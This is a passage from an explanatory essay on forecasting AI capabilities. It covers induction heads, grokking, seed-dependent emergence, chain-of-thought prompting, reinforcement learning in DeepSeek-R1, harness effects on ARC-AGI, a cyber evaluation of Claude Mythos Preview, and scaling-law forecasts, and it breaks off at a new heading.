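Three further tests suggest that the heads cause the improvement, at least in small models. Induction heads normally require two attention layers, and models with only one layer developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning. The team then altered the architecture so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key, which is the information the first head normally supplies. With this change, one-layer models learned to use context, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. Finally, removing the induction heads from small trained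 models without feed-forward layers eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

For large models, the evidence is only correlational, and the researchers had just 15 snapshots of each model. Another change that happened at the same time, such as the network learning to combine layers in general, could have produced both results.

A toy calculation shows how small, regular training steps can lead to a sudden change when two parts depend on each other. Let the strength of a skill be s = ab, the product of two weights, and let the loss be ½(1 − s)². The gradient for a is −b(1 − ab), so a hardly changes while b is close to zero, and vice versa. If both weights start at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.01, s takes about 580 steps to reach 10% and only about 220 more to reach 90%. An induction head depends on an earlier head in a similar way, because it has nothing to find until the earlier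 head has copied something.

When induction heads form depends on the training set-up. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that they form later when the training passages are longer. But nearly all the models that Olsson and colleagues studied formed them after about the same number of tokens, whatever the model's size. Induction heads are therefore good evidence that a network can learn something suddenly during training, but they don't explain why GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers with 13 billion parameters and not with 6 billion.

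### Grokking

When the OpenAI researchers in the first section accidentally left their runs going for days, they found another kind of sudden learning. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small Transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. In one case, they trained a network on half of all possible division problems. It got nearly all of them right within 1,000 training steps, but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the half it hadn't been trained on.

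In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a one-layer Transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The trained network treats the numbers as positions on a dial:

1. It represents a by cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), where k is a whole number, and does the same for b.
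2. It multiplies and adds these values to get the cosine and sine for a + b. For example, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the correct answer.
4. It repeats this for several values of k and adds up the scores.

If a is 100 and b is 50, the sum is 150, which wraps around to 37. At c = 37, a + b − c is 113, a whole number of turns, so the score is 1. With only one value of k, two wrong answers would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish them reliably from the right answer. Different values of k give these near-perfect scores to different wrong answers, so adding up the scores makes the right answer stand out. The network ended up using five values of k.

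Nanda and colleagues examined copies of the network saved during training and found that it developed this method, which nobody had programmed, in three stages. During about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the examples. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the dial method, but its accuracy on new sums stayed poor because the memorised answers interfered. Training also included weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights and so favours methods that work with small ones. In the last stage, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

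When the researchers kept only the five frequencies in the network's calculation, the loss on new sums started to fall well before the full network's did. The sudden success therefore followed a long period of gradual progress that the ordinary test didn't detect. But the researchers could build this more sensitive measure only after they knew the method the network ended up using, so it would not have helped anyone predict the first case of grokking.

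By contrast, language models train on a huge collection of text and usually haven't memorised most of it. Du and colleagues suggest that a model might still overlearn one narrow pattern, such as addition, while it has a lot left to learn about the rest. Berti and colleagues report that Abramov and others produced grokking in 2025 on questions that require combining several real-world facts, but only by adding extra facts to the training data.

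### How small steps make a smooth curve

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile sudden learning with smooth scaling laws in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that predicting text depends on a very large number of separate skills, which they call quanta. In their model, a network either has a skill or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently useful skills first.

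Suppose the share of tokens that need the kth most common skill is proportional to k^(−1−α). Once a network has learned the n most common skills, the share of tokens that need a skill it lacks is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, its reducible loss follows a power law in model size. With α = 0.076, doubling the number of parameters cuts that loss by 5%, as Kaplan and colleagues measured.

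In this version of the model, the thousandth skill matters for only one token in about 23,000. Learning it lowers the reducible loss by less than 0.01%, too little to notice on a graph, but takes the network from failure to success on a test made up entirely of such tokens. If a task needs the 200th, 3,000th and 40,000th skills together, a network with 39,000 skills still can't do it.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by giving small networks a mixture of simple yes-or-no puzzles, some much more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. In language models, the loss on some tokens fell suddenly as the models grew. The loss on other tokens fell gradually, perhaps because several skills helped predict them.

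This remains a hypothesis because nobody has a list of the skills in a real language model. Schaeffer and colleagues call it very interesting and say it needs more study. Still, average loss can fall smoothly even if it averages over thousands of sudden changes, so only a smooth curve for the task itself is evidence that the model learned that task gradually.

### The same recipe with different results

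If sudden learning depends on two parts of a network coming together, luck could influence whether it happens. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of the same models with different random seeds. The copies' scores often formed two clusters rather than one, separating those that had acquired a skill from those that had not.

Suppose the successful copies score 95% and the failures 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily with model size.

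| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average score of many copies | 14 | 32 | 50 | 68 | 86 |
| One possible set of single runs | 5 | 5 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The average rises in a straight line, but a laboratory that trains one copy at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5 to 95, and the size at which it occurs is random. Developers of large models can usually afford only one full run per size, so their graphs could look like the bottom row even if nothing special happens at any particular size.

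According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers trained 200 to 250 small Transformers at each size for counting and addition tasks. For ordinary language, they took two trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training from 80 seeds on a mixture of web text and practice questions for MMLU. The chance of success rose smoothly with size. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous score based on loss, which sometimes revealed a group of failures that accuracy had hidden. The Qwen experiment is less realistic than a full training run because only part of the network started from random weights.

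*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links the luck to changes inside the network. It examines ten versions of each of five public language models from the Pythia family, which have 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared suddenly during training, when the model learned the attention patterns that a task relies on, such as an induction head. The timing varied from seed to seed.

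The order in which skills appear may be easier to predict than the timing. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) covers six model sizes, with three random seeds each. The point at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 training steps between seeds, but models always learned the easy tasks first. In all 54 cases, a change in RankMe, a measure of how many independent directions a network's internal vectors use, came before the model learned the hard task. RankMe could therefore be a useful warning sign, but the 54 cases include only tasks that a model went on to learn, so they don't show how often it would give a false alarm.

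Fine-tuning can produce the same kind of split. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) repeatedly trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on 2,000 examples from a test of whether answers contain made-up information. The runs differed only in their random seeds. Most scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required standard, and several scored close to chance. Almost no run scored near the average. The seed also determined which examples each run received, but earlier studies had found failures even when every run used the same examples.

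Other reports of sudden change in small models are less convincing. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare letter by letter. They report that early in training its output changed abruptly from fragments to real words, and that the change does not show in the loss. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so this could easily be another effect of scoring. They also trained only one network, so we can't tell how much the result depends on the random seed.

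In a 2025 study cited by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed the scores of several thousand public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jump with size on any of them. But the models also differed in their data and training. If the size at which an ability appears depends on these differences, a curve fitted to all the models will be gradual even if each model learned suddenly.

### What counts as emergence

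The word "emergence" came from the study of complex systems, and some researchers in that field think AI researchers use it too loosely. In a 2025 paper that Berti and colleagues discuss, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that a jump on a benchmark is not enough to show that an ability is emergent. In physics, a gas has emergent properties because one can predict its behaviour from a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without tracking single molecules. By the same standard, an ability is emergent only if one can predict what the network will do from a simpler description that leaves out the individual weights.

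They set a higher standard of evidence for language models than for a gas, because a model learns from text that is already highly structured. An impressive answer may only show that the model has absorbed the right material. They want evidence that the network has reorganised itself, for example by compressing what it has learned or by using one method for very different tasks.

Nanda's adding network is a good candidate under this definition, since a short piece of trigonometry explains its answers better than a list of its weights would. GPT-3's arithmetic isn't, because nobody has found the method it uses. Berti and colleagues say that researchers have not tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list against the definition. An ability could also develop gradually and still meet the definition, so abilities that meet it may or may not be predictable.

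Many papers make a comparison with melting ice, which has a similar weakness. Havlík points out that ice melts because its temperature changes, not because there is more of it. Comparing a small language model with a large one is more like comparing an ice cube with an iceberg. Following one model through training is closer to watching ice warm up.

### Metrics and learning

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking a supposed jump by changing the metric, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompt, and looking for a mechanism inside the network. The prompt can matter a great deal. In a 2023 study of 22 tasks by Lu and others, summarised by Berti and colleagues, language models did barely better than chance on all but two tasks when the prompt contained no examples. Much of what looked like separate new abilities in those models may have been a single ability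 to learn from context. Newer models can do far more without examples.

GPT-3's steep rise in multi-digit arithmetic comes mostly from how its answers were scored, since rescoring the same answers shows gradual improvement. Sudden changes during training reflect changes in what the model has learned. The formation of induction heads is visible in the training loss, and the split between runs with different random seeds remains under a continuous score. For MMLU, the evidence suggests a real threshold followed by gradual improvement.

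It is harder to say whether sudden learning explains the jumps in the largest models. Researchers can train a small network 200 times and examine how it works, but doing that with a model the size of GPT-3 would be extremely expensive. If the random seed also affects which skills large models learn, then even a developer who understood the process perfectly could give only the probability that the next training run will produce a particular skill.

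## Gains made after pretraining

Developers can make a model much more capable after pretraining, sometimes with more training and sometimes with only a different prompt or better software around the model. A forecast based on the size of the pretraining run misses these gains.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

An ordinary few-shot prompt contains a few questions with their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022) added the working before each answer. In one example, the question is how many tennis balls Roger has after starting with five and buying two cans of three. An ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the new prompt first shows that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

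The next question is how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys six more. The model answered 27 after the ordinary example. After the example with working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right.

The team wrote eight examples like this and tried them on several existing models without changing any weights. The table gives the share of problems each model solved on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

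| Model | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The previous best result was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task, with a second model to check its answers. The GPT-3 models in the table were probably later versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Small models did worse with the new prompt because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

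The gain was largest on problems with several steps. The largest PaLM went from 42% to 95% on one set of these, but scored 94% with either prompt on single-step problems. Writing out the steps turns one hard problem into several easier ones. *NN Inner Monologue*, an essay on the technique, explains the larger gain with the same arithmetic that applies to ten-token answers: every step has to be right, so a small improvement in accuracy per step makes a large difference to the final result.

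The essay also suggests that the written steps act as a working memory. A Transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that answers immediately can do very little calculation first. Most text on the web leaves out intermediate steps, which may be why models of that time rarely wrote them out unless prompted.

Wei and colleagues tested other explanations on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. It solved 6.5% of the GSM8K problems with the ordinary prompt and 14.3% with the chain of thought. When the examples had a row of dots in place of the reasoning, so that the model produced extra tokens but no written reasoning, it solved 6.4%. When the reasoning came after the answer, it solved 6.1%. So the model improved only when it wrote out the reasoning before the answer.

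Nobody had predicted that GPT-3 could solve problems better by working through them step by step. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, players of AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, and other early users discovered this in July 2020. GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication, but it could often get the answer if a fictional character in the game explained the working. Several academic groups later rediscovered the trick. Researchers had also been training models to write out their reasoning since 2017, and Wei and colleagues describe their method as combining that idea with few-shot prompting.

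Their paper came out 19 months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, an online note, says this delay suggests that developers may not be able to measure a model's abilities reliably before release. The players found the trick within weeks, but nobody measured how much it helped until much later.

A failed prompt is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. When Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them could not write a prompt that worked, despite their best efforts. A third wrote a prompt with which the model did the task perfectly.

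### Gains measured in compute

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gains of chain-of-thought prompting and more than a dozen other techniques that developers apply after pretraining.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times as much |
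| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times as much |

The estimation method gives only a lower limit for many of the gains. For example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and a set of tools did better than GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute. The tools were therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, but the comparison can't show how much more.

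Gains also varied enormously between tasks. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions gave a gain of over 3,900 on that task and none on many other language tests.

These figures describe models from 2020 to 2023. Developers have since built most of the techniques into their products, so a new model's published score usually includes the gains already, and a forecaster who added them would count them twice. Later estimates tend to be less specific. For example, the Epoch AI researcher's estimate of a tenfold gain per year does not separate post-training from better pretraining.

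### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to imitate worked examples. Reinforcement learning can instead train it to find reasoning that leads to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early large model trained this way, but OpenAI did not publish its training method. DeepSeek published its own in January 2025.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 and trained it into a model called R1-Zero. The researchers gave it no examples of human reasoning, because they thought these might limit what it could discover. A single training step went as follows:

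1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with its reasoning before the final answer.
2. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against a set of tests, and gave a reward for correct results. It gave another reward for laying out the response in the required format.
3. For each question, the program compared the 16 rewards. An answer with reward r got a score, called its advantage, of A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation).
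4. The program adjusted the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four of the 16 answers to a question are correct, each correct answer earns a reward of 1, and all 16 have the right format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and wrong answers have one of −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so each rare success has a stronger effect. Zoph and Le's controller, which designed neural networks in 2017, also learned by comparing each reward with an average.

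If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about one chance in 600 of getting at least one right answer in a group of 16. With a success rate of 5%, the chance is 56%.

The program also limits how far a single step can change the model. For each answer it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

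where ρ is the probability of the answer's tokens under the new weights divided by their probability under the old ones, and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once ρ has reached 1 + ε for a good answer, raising it further brings no benefit. A small penalty also keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself.

At the start, the model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. After 10,400 training steps, it solved 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's score. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised this to 86.7%.

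Those steps involved about 5.3 million answers. If they averaged 10,000 tokens each, the total was 53 billion tokens, or about 0.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Their share of the cost was probably higher, because chips are less efficient when they generate text one token at a time.

R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200 because the researchers doubled the limit on each answer, which had been 32,768 tokens. Someone who saw only the graph could easily have mistaken the jump for a sudden change in what the model had learned.

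The researchers also describe an "aha moment" during training, when the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often as it reconsidered its work. It is hard to know what this meant inside the network. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that reasoning models are more accurate, but that the reasoning they write does not necessarily reflect what happens inside them.

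R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered performance.

### Does the training add abilities?

R1-Zero might have learned to solve problems that its base model, the pretrained model it started from, could never solve. Or it might have become more reliable at finding solutions that the base model produced only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

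They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they generated n answers, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random are all wrong.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@256 is close to 100%. If training then raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its pass@1 rises to 45% and its pass@256 falls to 50%.

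Something similar happened, to a lesser degree, when the team trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
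| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as likely as the base model to solve a new problem on the first attempt. With 256 attempts, however, it solved about 43 fewer of the new problems. The team found the same pattern in coding and in problems with pictures. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 with many attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

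Lucky guesses could produce this result on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues removed the problems that seemed easy to guess, and the pattern stayed the same. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems, and found at least one valid solution by the base model for five of the six problems they could judge. The coding results are stronger evidence, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

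The study found that other kinds of post-training can add abilities. In distillation, a model learns from a stronger model's answers. A Qwen model trained on R1's answers solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given.

One reply is that the distinction matters little in practice. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is not much use unless someone can pick out the right answer. Training that makes the first attempt reliable gives the user an ability they did not have before.

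Another reply is about long problems. If a problem has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, it would solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allows 256 attempts. If training raised the success rate on each step to 95%, the model would solve the problem 36% of the time. The model could not learn this from 20-step problems alone, because it would almost never get a reward, but it could start with two-step problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum of this general kind can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

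Longer training may also change the result. In 2025 researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps in a project called ProRL. They reported that it solved some kinds of puzzle on which its base model failed at every attempt. Yue and colleagues, whose own runs were short and used fairly small models, had left open whether more training would have this effect.

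There is good evidence that short training runs mostly make existing solutions more reliable, but it does not establish a general limit. If there were such a limit, a developer could forecast what reinforcement learning would achieve by sampling the base model many times beforehand. The forecast would still be rough, because all six training methods the team compared left the model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

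### The same model in two harnesses

Software around a model can also change its results. The ARC-AGI tests, which the ARC Prize Foundation runs, show how much.

In the original version, a program is given a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the foundation's report on its contest, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. The report called the test undefeated "by a considerable margin" and said new ideas were still needed.

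Later the same month, the foundation announced that o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, had scored 75.7%. With about 172 times as much computation, which let it make many more attempts at each puzzle, it scored 87.5%. The contest's programs had to run within a tight computing budget and faced a different set of puzzles, so their scores are not directly comparable with o3's. OpenAI had also trained o3 on many of the public practice puzzles. Still, GPT-4o, a model from the previous generation, had scored only about 5%. Few readers of the contest report would have expected so large a rise within weeks.

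Entrants to the 2025 contest faced harder puzzles. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best systems worked in a loop, proposing a solution, checking it against feedback and trying again. The winner scored 24%.

The newest version is a set of small games. Players get no instructions and have to explore to work out what their actions do and what counts as winning (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%.

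In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

A model's context is the text it can draw on when it chooses its next move. In a long game the context fills up, and the harness can keep only some of the text. If it drops the record of what a button did 50 moves ago, the model has to test the button again. Good context management could make a very large difference in games like these, though we can't tell from the two scores alone which feature helped.

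Using far more computation on the same model added 12 points to o3's score, while changing the harness added 37 to Astra's. The foundation sensibly uses the standard harness to compare models, since otherwise a company could outscore others with better software alone. But anyone who wants to know what Astra can do in practice also needs the higher score, because customers can use such software too.

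### Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders often can't tell which change produced a jump. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong computer security abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

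The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It finished the simulation in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. It failed to complete a second simulation. Neither network had active defenders, so the institute could not say how the model would do against a well-protected target.

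Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities and that they followed from general improvement. Beren Millidge, who has argued that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, had no inside information but suspected that Anthropic had used reinforcement learning on security tasks. Security tasks suit reinforcement learning because it is much easier to check whether an attack worked than to devise one. He also pointed out that the gains were largest in security, smaller in programming and smaller still in most other subjects, whereas he would expect a bigger pretraining run to help more evenly.

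The scores fit both accounts. General improvement can also produce uneven results, because a small gain in reliability matters most in long tasks. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time completes all 32 in 3% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 96% of the time does so in 27%. Programming skill also carries over to security work, so reinforcement learning on ordinary programming could have helped without counting as explicit security training.

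Anthropic has not published a record of the tasks used in training, which would do much to settle whether the abilities came from general improvement or targeted training. If they came from general improvement, measures of general ability should give forecasters some warning of the next such jump. If they came from targeted training, the timing depended on a decision inside one company.

### Why forecasts from pretraining compute miss these gains

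Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that forecasters had paid little attention to gains made after pretraining. Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss, which OpenAI nearly achieved for GPT-4, would have missed these gains. For example, GPT-3's loss on web text was the same before and after people learned to prompt it for its reasoning.

The gains can also arrive faster than compute grows. Compute grows about fourfold a year, so a compute-equivalent gain of 9, the lower limit for chain-of-thought prompting, equals about 19 months of growth. Anyone with access to a large enough model could get this gain as soon as they knew what to type. Tests on the smallest models would not have revealed it, because the technique lowered their scores.

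Once people know about a technique, they can measure how its benefits grow. AISI found that models completed more steps of the simulated attack when it let them use more tokens, up to its limit of 100 million, and it expected further gains beyond that. Forecasters can also extrapolate from overall results, such as the capability indices that began to rise faster in 2024. These results include post-training gains from any source. Nobody could have used either approach in June 2020 to predict that GPT-3 could do multiplication if a character in a game talked through the steps.

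## Predicting a larger model's abilities from smaller ones

Before a developer pays for a large training run, it can train a series of much smaller models with the same recipe, measure them and extrapolate the results to the size it wants. This method predicts loss well but particular abilities much less reliably. Ganguli and colleagues warned that a company that can calculate how much the loss will fall with more compute has a good reason to build a bigger model, even though nobody can predict which abilities, useful or harmful, the model will have.

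### GPT-4's loss and its coding score

OpenAI made the best-known forecasts of this kind for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the team fitted a formula for loss, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. The team measured loss on code from OpenAI's codebase that it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run, and the final loss matched the prediction almost exactly.

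The team also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. In models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the pass rates roughly followed

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. Suppose a small model's pass rates have a geometric mean of 10%, which makes the left side 2.30. If that number halves with every hundredfold rise in compute, a model with a hundred times the compute will have a value of 1.15, or a pass rate of 32%.

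The formula breaks down for a problem that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method gave no forecast for problems that small models never solved, which are the ones where an entirely new ability would show.

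GPT-4 also reversed a trend on a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth making regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a decline.

### A test score in two steps

For other tests, developers often split the forecast into two steps. They fit one curve relating compute to the loss on the correct answers, and another relating that loss to the test score. The second curve is usually S-shaped, because scores start at the level of guessing, rise steeply and then level off.

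Suppose three small models take a test with four options per question, and the best-fitting curves are

L = 0.40 + 0.80 × (C/10¹⁹)^(−0.1)

score = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(12(L − 0.75)))

For a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, C/10¹⁹ is 10,000, and 10,000^(−0.1) is 0.40. The first formula then gives a loss of 0.72, and the second turns that into a score of 70%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss on correct answers | Score, first curve | Score, second curve |
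|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.20 | 25% | 25% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.04 | 27% | 27% |
| 10²¹ | 0.90 | 35% | 35% |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 0.72 | 70% | 59% |

The last column uses a different S-curve, 0.25 + 0.45/(1 + e^(12.7(L − 0.807))), which levels off at 70% instead of 100%. A test could have such a ceiling if many of its official answers were wrong. The two curves fit the small models equally well, but their predictions for the large one differ by 11 points. An error of 0.02 in the forecast loss would change the first curve's prediction by another four points.

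Meta's Llama 3 team used this method in 2024 to forecast its largest model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The team trained small models for the forecast using at most 10²² FLOP each, and trained the largest model using 3.8 × 10²⁵. The forecast was only slightly too low. For the second step, the team added results from Llama 2 models, some of which were much more capable than the small models, so it did not have to guess the upper part of the S-curve.

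In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI predicted the test scores of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from a "ladder" of small models trained with about 1% of the larger models' compute. On four multiple-choice tests, their forecasts for both models were within two percentage points of the actual scores. The forecasts were less accurate on tests where the score varied a lot from one saved copy of a model to the next.

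### How often the forecasts fail

Averages over many tasks are easier to forecast than single tasks. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated BIG-Bench scores to models with ten times as much compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average of a group of hard tasks and 18 points for an individual task.

Many individual tasks have no smooth curve to extend. *Intuitions on Language Models* (Wei, 2024) sorted 202 BIG-Bench tasks by how accuracy changed with compute. Accuracy rose smoothly on 29% of them and was emergent on 33%. It stayed flat on 22%, fell on 2.5% and had no clear relation to scale on 13%.

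Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho found much the same in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which reanalyses other researchers' published results for 46 tasks. The usual simple relation between loss and score fitted well on only 39% of them. On the rest, scores jumped, followed no clear trend, or got worse as loss improved. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could also alter the trend completely, so a formula that one laboratory has checked may fail in another.

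Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast partly because it also depends on how much probability a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.010, 0.005 and 0.005, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. The right answer is the most probable option, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 0.04 but one of the wrong ones 0.05, so it gets the question wrong even though its loss on the right answer has improved from 3.91 to 3.22.

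Rylan Schaeffer and another group of colleagues traced this effect through twelve benchmarks and five model families in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They started with the log-probability of the right answer, which followed compute closely. They then converted it to a probability, to a share of the probability given to the listed options, and to a mark of right or wrong. The link with compute weakened at each step. Predicting accuracy therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale, which few forecasters had tried to do.

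The training text also matters. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compares models trained on different collections of text and finds that scores on many standard benchmarks closely follow how well the training text's word frequencies match the benchmark's. If a developer changes the data between the small runs and the large one, a curve based on compute alone won't account for the effect of that change.

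### Learning from other people's models

Outsiders can't see a company's small trial models, and training their own series of models of increasing size is expensive. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto instead used about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). The models came from many developers, some of whom got much better performance from the same compute than others, so the points on a plot of score against compute would have been widely scattered.

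The team made a table of every model's scores on standard benchmarks and looked for a few underlying numbers for each model that could approximately reproduce the table. Three numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation, and one alone accounted for about 80%. Within each family of models, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, but the team could estimate a model's score on a harder task from its three numbers, using the same S-curve for every family.

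The team fitted curves to weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones on several tasks that other researchers had called emergent. It also used GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, so nobody could have made that second prediction before GPT-4 existed. Forecasting a future model's abilities also requires assuming that its developer will turn compute into ability at a known rate.

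### Fine-tuning to find an ability early

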